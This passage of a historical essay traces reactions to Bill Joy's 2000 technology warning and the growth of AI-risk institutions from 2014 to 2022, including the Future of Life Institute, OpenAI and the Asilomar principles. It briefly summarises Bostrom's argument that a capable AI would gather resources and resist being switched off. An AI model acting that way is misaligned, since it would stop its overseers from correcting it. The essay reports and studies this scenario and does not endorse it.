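On 1 April Joy met Kurzweil and Moravec at a Stanford symposium, organised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Joy accepted much of what the other two predicted and disagreed mainly about whether to welcome it. When the online magazine Salon invited him that month to criticise Moravec's favourable view of evolution, he answered that people had designed the American Constitution and the economic system, and so could choose what was good for them, whatever "someone's notion of profit or destiny" required. *Bill Joy interviewed in Salon* (T0Morrow, 2000), a post to a mailing list of technology enthusiasts, objected that Joy misunderstood how order can arise without a designer. The objection is right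 about markets, which nobody planned as a whole, but it does not show that an order that arises this way will have room for people.

The attention lasted for months. In July Karin (2000), the director of a national supercomputing partnership, reported that the article was still "getting a lot of buzz", and *Wired* printed replies from 85 readers over about ten pages. In November the magazine *Brill's Content* put Joy on its list of influential people because of the essay. Kilty (2000) wrote in *Bill Joy's Fears* that the premise had intrigued him so much that he had to read the essay, but that the essay soon disappointed him badly.

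### Readers who listened because it was Joy

Gibson told his audience that Joy's warning was causing such a stir because it came from "one of the key architects of the information age".

Several well-known readers of *Wired* praised Joy mainly for speaking out. The novelist Bruce Sterling approved of a technologist who stepped up "like a responsible adult" with a moral crisis and a personal confession. Joy reminded Tim O'Reilly, who ran a computer-book publisher, of the painter Joshua Reynolds, who repudiated a lifetime of academic art in his farewell speech to the Royal Academy. Joy, however, did not repudiate his own past work. He wrote that he felt a deeper responsibility for the work he might yet do, not for the work he had already done.

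Most of the printed replies were at least partly favourable, according to *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a post to the same mailing list. Its author had expected readers to "rake Joy over the coals" and was disappointed, which makes the report easier to believe. These letters do not show what readers in general thought, since they came from people who cared enough to write and *Wired*'s editors chose which ones to print.

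### The charge of celebrity

In a June 2000 article, Postrel called Joy "a techno-celebrity of the first order" and said his black clothes and narrow glasses looked more like Hollywood than Silicon Valley. She thought he was the perfect authority to book on television, with the perfect message, because he was a scientist saying that scientific research should stop. Press accounts had treated this as news because it was so unusual.

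This explanation of the coverage is convincing, and it fits the experiments on speakers who argue against the position expected of them. But it does not show whether Joy was right, and Postrel did not claim that it did. Most of her article attacks his proposal.

Postrel's best argument starts from Joy's own premise that anyone with the right knowledge can make these things. If so, inspectors would have to watch every garage, basement and mountain hideaway on a planet of six billion people. Governments would want the weapons, poor countries would want the wealth, and some rich eccentric would always pay for research into living longer. Joy had written that humanity could decide what to relinquish "if we could agree, as a species, what we wanted". Postrel answered that it could not agree, and that people should therefore learn as much as possible, so that they would have many ways to recover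 from a disaster. The United States had given up biological weapons, but it had kept its disease-control agency and continued to vaccinate its soldiers.

Joy took up the same question in his interview with Walker, without mentioning Postrel. He said some people thought that nothing could stop the technologies and that society should invest in solutions to the problems each one created. He replied that an attacker has the advantage because a defence must be perfect. Defenders have to stop every virus, including the ones nobody has seen before.

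The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If a defence stops 99 per cent of attacks, the chance that it stops all of 100 independent attacks is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so at least one will probably succeed. But relinquishment has the same weakness. Inspectors who find 99 of every 100 secret laboratories will probably miss at least one in the first hundred, and after a ban the rest of the world may know less about how to respond. Joy admitted to Walker that the institutions for making such collective decisions did not exist, and that "we'll have to develop some new mechanisms".

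The Foresight Institute's *Postrel responds to Bill Joy* praised Postrel's rebuttal as well informed and regretted that she would not get a tenth of Joy's media coverage. The institute was not neutral, since Drexler had founded it to prepare society for nanotechnology. But anyone who answers a famous insider is at a real disadvantage, because nobody is surprised when a writer defends technology in a magazine known for defending it.

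Kurzweil's objection was milder. He told *Wired* that he and Joy disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how broad a ban should be. He argued that abandoning whole areas of technology would drive the work underground and leave all the expertise with the least responsible people, but that giving up narrowly chosen lines of work could buy time to build defences. The novelist Vernor Vinge added a useful test: a ban is probably bad if its enforcers must keep the forbidden technology to enforce it. Either man's version would have been easier to act on than Joy's, though neither said which narrow lines of work to give up.

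### Respect for the man, doubts about the reasoning

Brown and Duguid (2000) replied within weeks of the essay's publication in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They called Joy "an awe-inspiring technologist" and said that everyone needed to listen when such a man described a juggernaut bearing down on society. They thought he saw the threat clearly but overlooked what could slow it. They attributed this to tunnel vision, a habit of following a technology forward as if people would do nothing about it.

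Their main example was nuclear power. Forecasters in the 1950s had expected a small reactor in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties drastically slowed the industry. Genetic engineering seemed to be slowing too, since Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds and consumers were boycotting modified food. In their longer reply a year later, they added the case of StarLink, a modified maize that had contaminated the food supply. Its maker had earned less than $1 million from licensing it and faced costs of hundreds of millions.

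These are good examples of how society restrains a product that companies want to sell. They apply less well to the danger Joy stressed most in the essay, a small group deliberately releasing a plague, because such a group has no customers to lose. When he talked to Walker, however, Joy moved closer to his critics' position. He said he worried less about "a Mission Impossible or James Bond megalomaniac" than about a normal business venture with a disastrous and unforeseen outcome. Regulators and angry consumers have some power over a normal business.

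Joy answered the argument about brakes by saying that they would work too slowly. He told Walker that technology was evolving about a thousand times faster than culture, and that society's ways of reaching agreement could not keep up. He did not explain how he had measured either speed. Still, a society can react only to dangers it notices in time, and it might have little time to notice a replicator.

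Brown and Duguid also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though every step after the first were trivial. They argued that nobody had laid out a detailed route from computer simulations of molecular machines to working ones, and that the leap from replicating molecules to a robot species was enormous. Their criticism of nanotechnology was sound, and both men had colleagues at Xerox who had run the simulations. They also wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language skills of a five-year-old. Later systems that learn from examples and converse fluently have made those two claims out of date.

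In the 2001 version, they also feared that Joy's gloom might leave society feeling powerless, because the remedies he proposed, such as individual scientists refusing dangerous work, seemed weak compared with the threat. Yet they were grateful to him. Thomas Malthus had predicted starvation and H. G. Wells had predicted that technology would crush society, and they argued that both men had helped prevent these outcomes by alarming people into action. If that is right, a warning can be valuable even if its forecast is wrong, and it is unfair to judge the person who gave it by whether the disaster happened.

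Another objection comes from the philosophy of mind. Joy discussed futures in which people download themselves into machines, which assumes that a person is a kind of software that can run on different bodies. Many philosophers deny this. One of them, John Searle, had told Kurzweil in the hotel bar in 1998 that robots could not be conscious. Joy himself doubted that anyone who moved into a machine would still be human. But his fear of replacement does not depend on whether robots can be conscious, since a robot could outcompete people for land and energy without consciousness. Kaczynski's other scenario does not depend on it either, because the danger there comes from a small elite that keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else.

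### The high-tech world at the peak of IPOs

Joy was disappointed by his own industry's response. In 2001 he said that the high-tech world had hardly reacted because the essay had appeared "at the peak of IPOs", the initial public offerings in which companies first sell shares to the public. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index did reach its high on 10 March 2000, three days before his week of broadcasts began. His explanation also fits with all the press attention, since television producers had less at stake in the future of nanotechnology than people who were about to sell shares in technology companies.

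Joy's complaint is too harsh, though, as a description of who answered him. Within about four months he had replies in print from the chief scientist of Xerox, the head of a national supercomputing partnership, a leading publisher of computer books, and Kurzweil. The complaint makes more sense if he was hoping for something other than articles. None of these people offered to stop or postpone any work, and Joy had not offered to either.

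## What became of the 2000 warning by 2013

Joy's essay seems to have led to almost no binding rules, but it clearly drew attention, despite the common verdict that almost nothing came of it. It may also have influenced investment. In 2006 Joy's own investment firm raised $200 million for defences against pandemics, and he claimed that his writing had helped to start the fund.

Public interest in Joy outlasted the broadcasts of March 2000 by several years. That October, Dixon (2000) reported in *Our Technological Future* that Joy was still giving talks or publishing articles on the subject at least once a week. The week after he left Sun, Joy appeared on WBUR's radio programme *The Future of Technology* (2003), whose web page read "People paid attention". In June 2004 The New York Times Magazine published another long article about his fears.

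### The suggestions hardly anyone noticed

Dixon also remarked that Joy offered few practical measures beyond relinquishment. Joy did publish a short list of suggestions in a Washington Post opinion piece soon after the essay came out, and three years later he still wished it "had received more attention".

In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, an interview with Reiss (2003) that *Wired* printed in December 2003, Joy said that few critics of his 2000 warning had considered the matter well, and that the most interesting ones had asked what people should do. When Reiss pointed out that he had not written about that, Joy replied, "If I had proposed a set of solutions, it wouldn't have been as striking."

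He was probably right. The fate of the opinion piece fits his explanation, although a short newspaper column published just after the same man's famous essay would have struggled anyway. But a striking essay mainly attracts attention and replies, whereas Berg's much duller letter of 1974 made a request that biologists could follow.

For his next attempt, Joy signed a book contract, moved into a New York hotel and filled a room with books about plague and nuclear explosions. By the end of 2003 he had written two manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought nobody needed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The second was about remedies, but he told Reiss that he was not satisfied with his own. He was holding it back because, he said, "You don't get two shots at something like this". In *Silicon Valley Saga*, a Wall Street Journal report, Grimes (2005) described the book as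 shelved. A year later Joy said he had abandoned it.

Joy had given a more personal reason in *Joy After Sun*, a conversation with Schlender the day after he resigned from Sun. He said that spending all his time on frightening subjects was "a very negative energy" and that he could not do it any more. He asked what good Orson Welles had done by terrifying radio listeners with *The War of the Worlds*. Yet he also said that he was thinking about a book of remedies and had some ideas for it.

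Joy was being honest when he withheld proposals he did not believe in. But this also kept others from improving them, even though Kurzweil, Vinge and Postrel had all shown in 2000 that they were willing to argue about remedies in detail.

### Waiting for a catastrophe

Reiss asked what would make scientists accept being told what to do. Joy answered, "Catastrophe." Some researchers wanted to publish the gene sequences of dangerous microbes online, and he predicted that after one serious accident people would want to jail them. He did not expect a proper discussion before "a really big accident, and maybe not even then". He thought investors would keep paying for genomics, nanotechnology and robotics because somebody else would bear the damage if things went wrong.

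The molecular biologists of 1975 are a counterexample, since they accepted limits before anyone was hurt. But they were a small group who depended on one main funder. Joy was writing about three large fields with a lot of private money, so he had some reason to be gloomier.

By this time Joy was asking less of governments than he had in the essay, which called for inspections. He said that he did not want the government to control technology, that centralised strategies failed, and that scientific communities had to police themselves. He still favoured an ethical oath, and he wanted international organisations such as Pugwash to promote good conduct. He also said he stood by everything he had written, but did not explain how inspections fitted with self-policing.

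Reiss suggested that a cynic would say the essay had drawn some attention and got Joy into an Audi advertisement, with the names of two Sun technologies painted on his face. Joy did not dispute this and replied that nothing would get done while the Bush administration was in power.

### The crash and the attacks of 11 September

The collapse of technology shares after March 2000 changed what interviewers asked Joy. By late 2003 Sun's shares had fallen 95 per cent from their peak, according to a sidebar to Reiss's interview, and its customers worried that the company might close. In 2000 Joy had made news by saying that technology was moving too fast. Now Reiss suggested to him that innovation was "supposed to be dead", and Joy insisted that conventional chips had at least another decade of progress in them. He and Schlender talked for three hours, mainly about the internet, viruses and the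 faults of Microsoft. A struggling industry was unlikely to give up research voluntarily, and the public had less reason to think that the industry was about to remake the human species.

The attacks of 2001 affected Joy more directly. He was living in New York, Sun had offices in one of the buildings that fell, and a friend of his was on one of the planes. He told Schlender that the day "rang a bell louder than any bell I could possibly ring".

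The attacks supported the part of Joy's argument that said a small group could do enormous harm, but not the part about new technology. As Joy told Huang (2006) in *How much do we need to know?*, the hijackers had crashed one invention of the early twentieth century, the aeroplane, into another, the skyscraper.

Governments now took the threat from dangerous individuals very seriously, but they treated it as terrorism. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in the autumn of 2001. In 2002 Congress required laboratories that held the most dangerous microbes to register, and their staff to pass security checks. This binding rule covered one of Joy's three fields and resembled something he might have asked for, but the anthrax letters are enough to explain it. It also controlled samples, while Joy had worried mostly about knowledge, and in 2005 American officials put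 the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus in a public database.

Joy disliked much of what governments did in the name of security. He told Huang that a million-dollar attack had caused a billion dollars of damage, and then a trillion-dollar response that made the problem worse. He feared a police state, and he gave Reiss the example of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search for terrorists in huge collections of personal data. His position was awkward because relinquishment, as he had admitted in 2000, would also reduce people's privacy, and it might have involved similar surveillance.

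### Insurance against disaster

Joy resigned from Sun in September 2003, after 21 years. He told Schlender that large projects took five years and that he did not want to "push this big rock up a hill again". He did not present his resignation as the act of conscience he had imagined in the essay. He had been ready to leave in 1987 and had thought about it again in 1994, before he published any warning.

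The following year he made the kind of proposal the essay had lacked. In The New York Times' *Proceed With Caution* (2004) he put the chance of a "civilization-changing event" in double digits, perhaps as high as 50 per cent. He wanted companies to insure against catastrophe if their peers judged their research risky, and he wanted guilds of scientists to have the power to withhold dangerous information. Markets, he said in a passage quoted by Heron, are "extremely good at go, they're not very good at stop". By 2006 he had extended the insurance idea to medicines. A company could sell a new drug once it had convinced an actuary, instead of a regulator, that the drug was safe.

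An insurer sets a premium mainly by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. Suppose, with invented figures, that an accident at a laboratory would do $10 trillion of damage and has a one in a million chance of happening in any year. A fair premium would be $10 million a year. If the real chance is one in 10,000, the premium should be $1 billion, and if it is one in 100 million, $100,000. Actuaries usually estimate such chances from records of past losses, which don't exist for a disaster that has not yet happened.

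No insurer could pay a $10 trillion claim, either. Private insurers had already refused to cover the worst possible nuclear accident, so in 1957 Congress capped the liability of American reactor operators. An insurance requirement also would not stop a group that meant to release a plague, because the group would not buy a policy.

Even so, this was a better proposal than relinquishment because it did not require everyone to agree on a list of forbidden subjects. It also suited the danger Joy had told Walker he feared most, an ordinary business venture that goes terribly wrong. A company facing a large premium would at least have to consider what could go wrong, and its insurer would have good reason to inspect the laboratory. But Joy conceded in 2006 that such policies were "not really in the political air", and blamed the administration of the day. Some scientists dismissed him as a neo-Luddite,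 or as a software writer with no authority on biotechnology.

### Joy as an investor

In January 2005 Joy joined Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm that had been one of Sun's original backers. Grimes reported that Joy said the *Wired* essay had helped shape his view of technology investing. According to Edge's *Bill Joy*, he was already an investor when the essay appeared, having co-founded a venture firm with Sun colleagues the year before, in 1999.

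John Doerr, a partner at Kleiner, said the firm wanted to help entrepreneurs "exploit the accelerating pace of innovation", which is nearly the opposite of relinquishment. Joy described his own work there in a February 2006 TED talk, *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*. He was delighted with carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that might improve fuel cells and water treatment. Nanotubes cannot copy themselves, so his enthusiasm did not contradict his warning about nanotechnology. He had also invested in companies that he expected to make computer chips about a hundred times better. Those investments are harder to reconcile with his essay, where he argued that faster chips made intelligent robots likely by 2030.

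Most of Joy's investments had little to do with the three fields he had warned about. Fortune's *Big changes coming to Kleiner Perkins* (2012) reported that he had concentrated on clean technology since joining the firm. His investments show no restraint comparable to Wiener's or Berg's.

### The pandemic fund

In October 2005, Joy returned to the subject of dangerous knowledge with Kurzweil, his old opponent from the Stanford debate. In *A recipe for destruction*, a New York Times opinion piece, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) objected to the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed 50 million people. According to the excerpt in the Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil, Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication*, they asked scientific organisations to reach international agreements limiting such publications, and wanted a new Manhattan Project to develop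 defences against viruses.

This request was much closer to Kurzweil's narrow version of relinquishment than to Joy's broad one. It concerned a single kind of publication, and any journal editor could tell whether it applied to a paper. It also came after the genome was on the internet.

In February 2006 Kleiner announced a $200 million Pandemic and Bio Defense Fund, half the size of its most recent general fund. Joy told the TED audience that the fund began after he and Kurzweil published their article, when Doerr and another partner, Brook Byers, became concerned and the firm started to look for gaps in the world's preparations. Byers gave BioWorld a different account, saying that the risk of a bird flu pandemic had inspired the firm during its strategic planning the year before.

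Both accounts may be true, because bird flu was in the news and the article compared the 1918 virus with the strains then spreading in Asia. Outsiders did connect the fund with Joy. VentureBeat's *Kleiner Perkins surprises with $200 million pandemic fund* (2006) said readers should expect such a fund from a firm with Joy as a partner, and linked to his essay. Institutional Investor's *Pandemic fund a natural for Kleiner* repeated a newspaper's statement that he and Doerr had warned for years about poor preparation for pandemics. But Kleiner did not mention Joy when it announced the fund, and Joy is not a neutral witness to his own influence. Even by his account, the partners were reacting to the 2005 article. The essay helped at most indirectly, by making people want his opinion on the subject.

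The fund was an ordinary investment in most respects. Its money came from the same investors as Kleiner's other funds and went to companies such as BioCryst, whose influenza drug American regulators approved for emergency use in 2009. In *Silicon Valley's earlier effort to stop pandemics like Ebola*, Primack (2014) asked the partner Beth Seidenberg why there had been no second fund. She said that returns would be "fine" and that the firm had decided to stop raising small specialised funds. She also said that Kleiner had backed only companies whose products could be useful without a pandemic, because a company that depended on one would be too risky.

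The most lasting result may have been political. Seidenberg told Primack that she had gone to Washington once or twice a month to help persuade congressional staff to create BARDA, a federal agency that pays for vaccines and drugs for public health emergencies. The agency dates from 2006, and Axios' *The legacy of Kleiner Perkins' 2006 pandemic fund* reports that BARDA gave the vaccine maker Moderna $483 million during the Covid-19 pandemic. The connection from Joy's essay to BARDA, by way of his article and the fund, is very tenuous. Primack and Axios tell the story without mentioning Joy, the evidence for Kleiner's part in creating the agency is Seidenberg's recollection, and such an agency had other supporters.

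The fund was also paying for defences, which Joy had considered inadequate in 2000 and still did. In the TED talk he said the investments would not solve the larger problem, because more technology cannot solve a problem with how technology is managed. In 2000 he had feared for the survival of the species, but in 2006 he told Huang that he did not believe humans would become extinct this century, "though we could make a pretty big mess".

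### Influence or coincidence

Joy's essay may also have influenced several other developments in these years. The U.S. *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) required the federal nanotechnology programme to consider ethical and social concerns, including artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". It also ordered a one-time study of whether self-replicating machines and other developments called for standards or guidelines. These provisions do not name Joy, but the combination of fears is very like his, so somebody involved may well have read him. The concern about self-replicating machines could also have come from Drexler, who had been writing about them since 1986. The act restricted no nanotechnology research and authorised about $3.7 billion for it over four years, some 18 times the size of Kleiner's fund.

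It is unclear whether Joy also influenced three small organisations, each of which had a more obvious origin. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to work on machines more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky had been writing about such machines since the 1990s, and at first he wanted to build one sooner, the reverse of what Joy recommended. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, founded in 2002, took its subject from Drexler. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, had published on human extinction before 2000. Joy's fame may still have brought such groups readers or donors, but such an effect is very hard to trace.

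In *Our Final Hour* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees warned of "bio-error and bio-terror" and gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. *Bill Joy on Civilization-changing Events* (2004), a blog post about Joy's interview in The New York Times, noted that the two men had a similar theme. The post shows that they shared some readers, but not that Rees wrote because of Joy. Joy gave his own estimate of 50 per cent a year after the book came out, so if either man took the figure from the other, it would have been Joy.

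The essay drew a lot of attention and many published replies, but no organisation founded in these years clearly owes its existence to it. Whether it led to any funding depends on how far one trusts Joy's story about the fund, and even if that story is right, the $200 million went into new products and none of it into restraint. No binding rule adopted by 2013 can be confidently traced to the essay. Joy had stopped campaigning long before then. He told the TED audience in 2006, "I really don't talk about this anymore", and he left no organisation to continue the campaign.

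## Warnings and new institutions in artificial intelligence, 2014 to 2022

Warnings about AI reached a wide audience in 2014, under better conditions than Joy had faced. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples, had improved quickly since 2012 at recognising images and speech, and in January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, Hassabis's London laboratory. By then a few small institutes were studying extreme risks, and their staff could use the attention to raise money.

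### Who gave the warnings of 2014

On 1 May 2014, The Independent published an article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, prompted by the film *Transcendence*. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They thought humanity was treating AI roughly as if aliens had announced that they would arrive in a few decades and people had simply replied that they would leave the lights on. They complained that few people outside four non-profit institutes did serious research on the subject, but they did not ask anyone to stop building AI.

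Only one of the four was an AI insider, Stuart Russell, who taught computer science at Berkeley and had co-written the standard textbook. Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists, and the headline named only Hawking. All four advised the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and four others had just founded. Moss (2014), on a Cambridge University website, also listed three of them as advisers to the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their article praised both organizations, but the newspaper's notes on the authors did not mention these advisory roles.

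Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher rather than a technology insider, published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. He argued that a very capable machine could have almost any goal, and would usually have reason to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off, since both would help it succeed. Its designers might therefore be unable to correct a mistake once it had become more capable than they were. Joy had worried most about malicious people and runaway replicators, while Bostrom worried about well-meaning engineers who specified the wrong goal. That problem is partly technical, so researchers can be employed to work on it.

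Elon Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably the biggest existential threat and that its developers were "summoning the demon". According to Live Science's *Elon Musk*, he also favoured regulatory oversight, perhaps international, which was more than the four scientists had asked for.

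Like Joy, Musk was an eminent technologist from an adjacent field, though he had more money in AI. He said he had invested for the sake of "keeping an eye on what's going on", Silicon UK reported. In November he repeated his warning over dinner at the house of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. The guests included Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) reports that Musk telephoned LeCun a few weeks later to ask which top AI researchers could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

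### When people began to link AI with extinction

Two researchers at the University of São Paulo studied Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 to find out when the public began to connect AI with risk. They used a theory called the social amplification of risk, which holds that scientists, journalists and campaigners make a hazard seem larger or smaller as they pass on news of it, and that the public's reaction has effects of its own, such as new laws or institutes. The researchers found that people associated the risk of AI mostly with existential risk, and that this association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. Since no disaster had caused it, they attributed it to experts who had taken public positions.

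The date fits, since Musk spoke at MIT in October 2014 and Hawking told the BBC in December that AI could end the human race. But neither man was an AI researcher, so if the experts include people like them, the result is weak evidence on whether insiders persuade the public better than other famous people do.

Dated posts also cannot show what would have happened if the experts had kept quiet. Bostrom's book, several films about intelligent machines and Google's purchase of DeepMind all came within about a year, and journalists chose whom to quote. The contrast with disasters is also weaker than it sounds, because nobody can compare the influence of experts with that of an AI catastrophe until one has happened.

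Twitter users are not a representative sample of the public, and someone who repeats a warning may be mocking it. In an early analysis, Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati (2017) found that both general users and specialists who tweeted about AI were optimistic about its progress, though the specialists were more negative. Talk about AI's dangers can therefore be mostly about extinction even while most people who discuss AI are pleased with it.

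### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute held a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, with support from the Cambridge centre and from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Russell, all three founders of DeepMind, and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft on the organising committee. Tegmark got the heads of a leading laboratory to help plan the meeting, whereas Joy had debated his opponents on stage.

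The organisers admitted no journalists, whereas the 1975 Asilomar conference had admitted sixteen. Nobody could repeat a speaker's words without permission. Participants discussed jobs, the route to human-level AI, and the law. On the Sunday evening they debated whether a machine might repeatedly improve its own design until it far surpassed people. Bostrom and Musk spoke, and the panel included Shane Legg of DeepMind, Yudkowsky, and Vinge, who had replied to Joy in 2000.

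On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute released an open letter with over 70 signatures, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). A week later Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, counted more than 4,000 signatures, and the total eventually passed 11,000. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio all signed, although none of them appears among the participants' biographies in the institute's *The Future of AI* (2015).

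The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, was mild. It recommended more research so that people could enjoy AI's benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls", and it stated that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The words "risk", "danger" and "extinction" do not appear. The wording was so broad that both people who expected AI to kill everyone and people who wanted more reliable speech recognition could sign it.

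Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, signed, but in 2018 he told a conference that among AI scientists the case for worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument". LeCun also signed and continued to call an AI apocalypse extremely unlikely. Researchers would have been almost as ready to sign if there had been no serious danger, so their signatures are poor evidence of one and better evidence that safety had become a respectable subject.

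Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Oxford supplied the detail in an attached document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015). They divided much of the technical work into four problems:

- verification, or proving that engineers have built a system to its specification
- validity, or making sure that a system which meets its specification does not behave badly anyway
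- security against people who tamper with it
- control, or keeping the ability to correct a system after it starts work

### Asking for research instead of restraint

The 2015 signatories asked their colleagues to do additional work, whereas Joy had wanted people to give up whole lines of research and Berg's group had asked biologists to defer two types of experiment. A researcher could agree to the 2015 request without cancelling anything, and might receive a grant.

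The request was easy to accept because it did not require researchers to stop any of their work. Berg's appeal had been convincing because its signers put off their own experiments, and this request involved no such sacrifice. Progress in AI would continue at full speed, and safety research would have to keep up. A laboratory could also hire a few safety researchers and point to them to defend everything else it did. The Future of Life Institute did not ask for a general halt until its pause letter of 2023.

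Supporters had good reasons for the change. Nobody in 2015 could say which experiments were dangerous, so a ban would have been as vague as the one Joy had proposed. No single agency paid for AI research as the NIH had paid for molecular biology, and companies would have ignored a request to stop. Research might also show what a sensible rule would be.

### Ten million dollars

On 15 January 2015 Musk pledged $10 million to the institute for research. He said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and that he agreed with them (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). Kumar (2015), writing for the institute in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, said the researchers' agreement had prompted his donation.

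Few cases link insiders' statements to money so directly. But Musk had called AI an existential threat three months earlier, so the letter is very unlikely to have convinced him of the danger. It probably assured him that serious researchers would want the money.

Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July the institute chose 37 to share some $7 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had added $1,186,000 after reviewing the applications with the help of Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers. It considered the institute's call for proposals the first formal one in the field. The winners included Russell, for research on how machines could learn what people value, and an Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy.

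Open Philanthropy acknowledged its reservations. Reviewers had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out. Perhaps partly for this reason, deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers and is the basis of the systems that alarmed people in 2023.

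The organisation also saw some risk that attention to the subject would provoke counterproductive regulation, but expected its grant to make this less likely on balance. It did not oppose all rules, but it was paying for research, not for a campaign to introduce them. Musk's gift was a twentieth the size of Kleiner's pandemic fund but, unlike the fund, it did not have to earn a return, and it went directly to the problem that the warnings described.

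### OpenAI

OpenAI also grew out of these fears. In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. In the email, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", taking as a model the atomic bomb project that Joy had used as a warning to technologists. It would have a non-profit structure and pay like a start-up's.

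Altman and Musk also discussed a public letter on regulation. In June Altman proposed releasing it once the laboratory was under way, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. He offered to leave Musk's name off and expected more people to support the letter after its release. "Agree on all", Musk replied. A request for rules may well carry more weight when it comes from someone who has to obey them, but the delay also gave the new laboratory time to start.

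Altman, Musk and their colleagues announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The backers pledged $1 billion, though The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) noted that the founders planned to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. OpenAI later said, as Fortune (2024) reported, that Musk gave the non-profit under $45 million and all other donors together gave just over $90 million. Those sums add up to about 13 per cent of the pledge.

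Donations on this scale could not pay for the computers the founders wanted. Musk left the board in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could pay investors a limited profit, and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Amodei, who had joined OpenAI in 2016, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to give safety more weight. By 2022 fear of AI had helped create two of the companies building the most powerful systems.

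Altman's reasoning depends on whether AI would have arrived at about the same time without him. If so, another careful laboratory at the front might improve the outcome. If not, he was helping to create the race he thought unavoidable, and every founder who reasons the same way makes that race more likely. Google already had DeepMind and far more money in 2015, which supports his reasoning. But OpenAI's success later pushed Google to release products faster, and nobody can know how much difference OpenAI made overall.

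### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a follow-up to its Puerto Rico conference at Asilomar, a deliberate reference to the biologists' meeting there in 1975. LeCun, Hassabis, Etzioni, Bostrom and Musk attended. Metz describes a panel whose nine members each had to say whether superintelligence was possible. Everyone said yes until it was Musk's turn, and he got a laugh by saying no.

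The participants adopted 23 principles, each approved by at least 90 per cent of those who voted on it. The principles went much further than the 2015 letter. Under them, AI developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and governments should avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons. People should also plan for catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and keep self-improving machines under strict control.

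The 2017 principles gave researchers no specific rules to follow, and they had no measurements, inspectors or penalties. The biologists' levels of containment, by contrast, had specified laboratory coats for one experiment and airlocks for another, and the NIH could take away a grant. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but its resolution had no legal force.

### Insiders who thought the danger remote

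Andrew Ng was as much an insider as Russell. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no realistic path from existing software to machines that "turn evil". He said that might happen in hundreds or thousands of years, and compared working on the problem so early to fighting overpopulation on Mars. He worried more about AI's effect on jobs. Fortune (2016) reported that he told a conference a year later that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one.

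Ng's argument is sound if the danger is centuries away and people will have time to prepare as it gets closer. Russell later answered that governments and companies were already spending heavily to reach human-level AI, so a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Ng's employer sold AI, so his reassurance suited the company, but that does not refute his view, just as Altman's interests do not refute Altman's.

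LeCun thought people would have to be very stupid to let AI threaten them. He argued in City AM's *Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity* that the will to dominate is a human trait, which machines would lack unless someone gave it to them. In a half-serious Facebook post of February 2016, he compared a dangerous AI to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. He suggested destroying any malevolent machine with a more specialised one.

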